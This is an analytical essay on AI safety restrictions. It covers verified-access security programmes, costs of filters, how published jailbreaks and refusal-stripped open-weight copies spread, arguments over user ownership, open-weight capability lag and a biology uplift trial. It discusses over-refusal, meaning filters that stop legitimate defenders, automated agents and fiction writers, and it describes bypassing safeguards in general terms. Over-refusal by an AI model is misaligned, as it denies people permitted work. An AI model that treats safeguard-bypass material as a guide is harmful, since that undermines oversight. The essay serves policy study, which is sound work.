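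Anthropic is unusually open about which organisations it may turn away. It considers whether it can confirm an organisation's identity, whether a government might force the organisation to hand over its access, and whether the work is mainly for military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible criteria for keeping a hacking tool from people who would misuse it, but they also mean that a competent defender can be refused access because of the country it operates in.

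Small businesses face a different obstacle because many of them hire outsiders to look after their security. A contractor that wants to run Claude on a client's systems needs a second approval for that service. Anthropic doesn't yet review applications for products that customers use themselves.

Verification also takes time. Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days, and some customers then wait about five more for its Mythos model. The attack on Hugging Face lasted less than a week. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after Hugging Face had finished its first analysis with GLM-5.2. Verified access resembles asking a librarian to switch off the filter. It can help an organisation that applied before an attack, but it is a poor remedy for one that discovers the need during an attack.

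Both programmes cover only computer security, so a virologist whose questions set off a biology filter can't use them.

### Time, computing and privacy

Small error rates matter more when work is automated. If an agent sent one request for each of the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log, a filter that wrongly stopped 0.05% of requests would interrupt it eight or nine times on average. The error rate would be far higher for material as suspicious as genuine attack code. Each interruption may stop the agent until a person notices and rewords the request, or leave a gap in the analysis.

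The filters also use computing power, though Anthropic's newest ones need very little. According to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face found the hosted models slower and more expensive for the investigation, but he didn't say how much of that was due to the safeguards.

A company can avoid a provider's filters by running an open-weight model itself, but Pouladian advises most small companies against this because the hardware and upkeep cost too much. Renting one from a hosting company is cheaper, but the host can apply its own filters. He recommends keeping accounts with several providers so that a refusal from one doesn't stop the work.

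The loss of privacy may matter more to professionals than any of these burdens. Many businesses pay for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers, but monitoring for abuse usually depends on keeping them. This is a particular problem for security work, because the requests may describe flaws that the company hasn't repaired yet, and anyone who stole the records could use them to break in.

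Professionals get fewer refusals by accepting more surveillance. OpenAI doesn't include zero data retention in Daybreak by default. Anthropic's programme requires customers to let it keep their data, with exceptions for some organisations, and by default people review what its automated systems flag. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form, excluded organisations that had zero data retention. The data retention requirement also applies to people who use Claude through other companies' products. *Cyber Safeguards*, from the coding tool Cursor, warns that zero data retention is off for requests to the verified versions of Claude.

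Buyers of copy-protected products have also given up privacy to use them, often without knowing it. The player on Sony BMG's discs sent a company server a code that identified the album, so the company could have recorded who was listening to what.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposes a partial remedy, a system that keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. This would reduce the danger of collecting many companies' secrets in one place. But some system still has to read the records to detect misuse, and the customers most worried about confidentiality will want to know what it reports to Anthropic.

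## Is a restriction that can be bypassed still worth having?

People who follow the rules bear these burdens, so a restriction has to prevent enough harm by others to justify them. How much harm it prevents depends on how many people get past it and what they can then do that they couldn't do before.

### How many people one break lets through

Suppose 100,000 people want a model to do something it refuses, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the restriction. On average, ten will succeed. The chance that at least one succeeds is

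1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000 ≈ 99.995%.

Suppose 100,000 people want to bypass a restriction and only ten can work out how. If one of the ten can share the method and it keeps working, all 100,000 can use it. If nobody can share it, or the provider blocks it at once, the restriction still stops 99.99% of them.

Many real cases lie in between. If a share *s* of the 100,000 use a published break before it stops working, about 10 + 100,000*s* people get through, up to 100,000. The shares in this table are only illustrations.

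| Situation | Share who use the break | People who get through |
|---|---|---|
| Served model, jailbreak kept secret or repaired at once | 0% | 10 |
| Served model, published jailbreak repaired quickly | 1% | about 1,010 |
| Served model, published jailbreak repaired slowly | 10% | about 10,000 |
| Open-weight model, altered copy online | 100% | 100,000 |

For a served model, repairing a break quickly can help more than strengthening the restriction. In the 1% case, making the restriction ten times harder to break would reduce the average from 1,010 people to about 633, because there would still be a 63% chance that somebody broke it. Repairing the break twice as fast would reduce the average to about 510, if people took up the jailbreak at a steady rate. But the provider has to notice the jailbreak and choose to fix it, and LayerX found that the loophole it had reported in Claude was still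 open weeks later.

Popular open-weight models belong in the last row, since copies that don't refuse requests now appear within about three days. The largest models are a partial exception. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 could run such a model or pay someone else to run it, the altered copy would let through at most 2,000.

People also differ in ability, which the example leaves out. The ten who succeed alone will tend to be skilled and determined, and the restriction will mostly stop people who would give up after a try or two. This is the argument for using restrictions to deter casual misuse, but it fails once the skilled people share what they have found. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many people give up after a refusal.

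### Locks and the laws behind them

Cory Doctorow, a writer who has campaigned against anti-circumvention laws for 25 years, thinks digital locks don't work at all. In *Are the means of computation even seizable?* (2025), a post on his blog Pluralistic, he argues that a manufacturer that puts the key in a device its adversary owns must make no mistakes, while the adversary needs to find only one.

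Doctorow also thinks the companies know this, because they spend heavily to keep breaking their locks illegal. The encryption in the messaging app Signal, by contrast, works whether or not the law forbids people to attack it. He observes that the people who still break into phones and apps are almost all anonymous hobbyists or teenagers. Professionals could make millions from the same work, but they would risk a $500,000 fine and five years in prison. He concludes that the law, rather than the code, protects the locks.

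The lobbying is weak evidence, since a shopkeeper who wants burglary to be illegal may still have a good lock. PC games don't fit the theory well either. The people who crack Denuvo are mostly anonymous and already ignore the law, yet some games have taken them weeks. Doctorow counts a lock as a failure if anybody can break it, but by Volckmann's estimates a games publisher only needs one that lasts about twelve weeks.

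Doctorow was writing about phones, cars and tractors, but his argument applies even more strongly to open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one has everything needed to alter it, and anti-circumvention law probably doesn't prohibit bypassing its refusals. The argument hardly applies to served models, because the provider keeps the weights under its own control, much as a bank, in Doctorow's comparison, keeps its safe in its own vault and not in a robber's workshop.

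### The owner's claim

Eric Hartford, a programmer who publishes models trained without refusals, objects to the restrictions on principle. In his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, he argued that a computer should do what its owner asks, as a knife or a car does, and that the owner is responsible for the result. He also complained that refusals impose one culture's values on everyone and obstruct legitimate work, such as writing a novel with evil characters.

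This is a good argument for letting people alter models they have downloaded. It doesn't mean that a developer must supply a model without refusals, or that users have any claim over a served model, which runs on somebody else's computer. The comparison with cars also supports some restrictions, because the law protects other people on the road by limiting what owners may do to their cars.

In *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, the philosopher Kevin Mills (2024) argues that developers should restrict a technology only to prevent accidental misuse or, where the restriction is proportionate, to prevent people from using it to violate others' rights. In his view, developers who claim authority to go further fail to respect their users' freedom, and some misuse is worth accepting for the sake of liberty.

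This test makes it easy to defend a refusal to help with a nerve agent, but not a government's ban on discussing Tiananmen Square. One harder case is ChatGPT's refusal to write a story in which the covid vaccine causes major health problems, an example from Mills's 2023 talk at a Massachusetts school, according to the Tang Institute's *Moral Guardrails in ChatGPT*. A novelist who wants that story violates nobody's rights, but someone could post the same text as news.

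Mills's two reasons also lead to different answers about restrictions that people can bypass. A restriction against accidents, such as an image filter in a children's app, can be fully effective even if anyone can switch it off, because the people it protects want it on. A restriction against deliberate harm has to stop some of the people who intend harm. If they can all download an altered copy, the restriction burdens only honest users, which is hard to call proportionate.

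### Can restrictions make people less safe?

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to open-weight models may move the danger elsewhere. He points out that most countries can't train an advanced model and many lack the hardware to run one. If people there can't get open-weight models legally, he expects them to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud companies and providers beyond the reach of Western regulators, where there is less oversight. He thinks subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more people under oversight.

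Some of his evidence comes from chip controls. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors in about eight months. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools.

Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows that the restrictions increased the danger. Smugglers might have bought far more chips if the sales had been legal. The employees in the survey were breaking their employers' rules, perhaps often by using an ordinary chatbot with all its safeguards in place. Hugging Face's switch to a Chinese open-weight model during its investigation is a better example of displacement, and the user there was a defender.

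A more basic difficulty is that nobody can oversee someone who runs a downloaded model at home. Gomes accepts this and wants to move the controls into hardware, with chips that can prove what they are running and limits on large workloads that don't provide such proof. That could make open weights safer, but it would also put a lock inside a machine the user owns, which is what Doctorow and Hartford object to. Gomes acknowledges that older chips and civil liberties would be problems.

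*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues more narrowly that in security work, providers' safeguards constrain only the people who comply with them. Its main example is the Hugging Face attack, because the attacking models belonged to a company that had deliberately reduced their refusals. The firm itself uses open-weight models for confidential material that can't leave its systems and for authorised attacks that commercial models refuse to help with.

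Keeping weights closed makes attacks harder for less capable attackers, as the same article concedes, and a provider's filters do too, so "nobody else" is an overstatement. Mishcon de Reya's claim that closed weights may gain time without changing the long-term outcome is more defensible. It recommends designing systems on the assumption that attackers have the same AI tools as defenders, just as cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the cipher.

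### Anthropic's position and the case for several layers

In July 2026 the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower cost, alarmed American companies and officials. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the American government not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic didn't sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a post on the company's website.

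Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones, because developers can hardly restrict or monitor their use and can't withdraw them. But he says forbidding American businesses to use them wouldn't help, because criminals who misuse them are unlikely to be running legitimate businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He says the tests would have to be global and include China to be effective.

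He also rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face takes the opposite view. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, replies that a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

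Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain from rules that hold back open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks and other critics warned of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety end up protecting the largest companies. Amodei would address this by exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure but doesn't want the AI companies to set the threshold alone. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check Amodei's claims, but it doesn't make them wrong. His claim that nobody can recall open weights is plainly true, but his claim about biology is much less certain.

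Casper and colleagues argue that imperfect safeguards for open-weight models are worth having because several weak ones can work well together. A developer could filter the training data, train the model to resist tampering, test it with attacks before release and then give access in stages. Staged release is useful even if the plan is to give everyone the weights eventually, because the developer can learn about unexpected uses in the earlier stages and cancel the last one.

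So far, few developers report doing this. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. The documentation for six described some safety filtering of their data. The documentation for one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, reported tests on versions the developer had tampered with, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Developers may have done more than they documented. But the argument that several weak safeguards together give useful protection doesn't support releasing a model with only one.

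### How much harm does a bypass add?

Even a complete bypass matters little if people could already do the same harm with a search engine, a textbook or another model. The harm that a model adds beyond that is its marginal risk. If *n* people with harmful aims get past a restriction, the added harm is roughly

*n* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀) × *D*,

where *r*₁ is each person's chance of success with the model's help, *r*₀ is the chance without it, and *D* is the damage that one success does. When *r*₁ and *r*₀ are equal, a bypass used by 100,000 people adds nothing. When the difference is large and *D* is an epidemic, ten people are too many.

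*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on this difference for biology. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial is a fair guide to what a novice gains by bypassing them.

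The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.759).

The AI group did better on some other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (*P* = 0.059), and the AI group finished about six days earlier on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group reached the step. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI may therefore have made no difference or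 even slightly lowered the success rate, but it probably didn't triple it.

The estimated multiplier for the three core tasks together was 1.32. That would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 8.7%, or about two more successes per hundred novices.

The participants' accounts help explain the modest effect. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle cells better than text can. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice couldn't recognise the errors. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users came to think less of the models' help.

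The trial is weaker evidence of safety than "no significant difference" suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The task design may also have hidden some of AI's effect. The researchers supplied the materials and equipment and split the work into separate tasks, so participants didn't have to plan a project or obtain supplies. A model might help more with those steps, or the project might fail at them.

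The trial also used models from summer 2025, and participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial does not cover people with biological training, who could spot a model's mistakes and use the rest of its advice.

The biology result can't be applied to computer crime, which doesn't depend on laboratory skill. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarised a test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Skilled people could already do this, but a lower price lets more people pay for it.

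Marginal risk also depends on what the developer compares a model with. OpenAI compared its altered gpt-oss partly with other open-weight models. That is reasonable for one release, but small increases can compound over several. If five developers in turn each release a model that raises an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the previous one, the chance ends up about 2.5 times as high, even though each developer can call its own contribution small. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

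### A lead of a few months

Once an open-weight model matches a served one, people can download a model with the ability that the served model's filters restrict. In the formula, *r*₀ has risen to *r*₁, so the filters prevent almost no further harm from that ability, however well they work.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were four months behind the leading model on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model hadn't been significantly better, using an index that combines many benchmarks. This method favours open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up when it is probably still slightly behind. If an open-weight model has to score strictly higher to count as having caught up, the lag is six months.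 The estimate doesn't cover Kimi K3, which was released after 28 May.

Epoch AI also thinks its estimate may be too short because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them for public ones, and because the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warned that some hosting companies run open-weight models badly, which could make the gap on private tests look larger than it is.

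The index allows a rough comparison between the models used in the laboratory trial and a newer one. GPT-5, the highest-scoring model that the trial's participants used, scores 150.0, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6. If general ability is a fair guide to ability in biology, then within eight months of the trial's end anyone could download a model that would give about as much help as the participants had.

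The lag seems to be slightly longer for hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched a closed model from four months earlier on narrow tasks and one from seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. AISI's previous estimate was six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months, using the newer GLM-5.3. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

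Many attackers will have to wait longer than that because they need hardware as well as weights. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year. A provider's restrictions may therefore withhold a new ability for about half a year from people who can rent powerful computers, and for up to a year from people with only a home computer. These estimates assume that open-weight developers keep up their pace and continue to publish what they build.

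How useful those months are depends on the danger. In computer security, a lead for defenders matters with each new model, because it can find flaws that older ones missed. If defenders get the model first, they can repair some of those flaws before attackers have an equivalent. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare. Defenders also need access to the model during those months, which providers' filters and slow approvals have sometimes prevented.

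A lead of half a year is worth much less against biological weapons if Amodei is right that defences take years. It would delay the danger by only a few months, after which anyone could download a model with the same ability. To delay it for longer, the developers of open-weight models would have to keep the same knowledge out of their models or withhold the weights.
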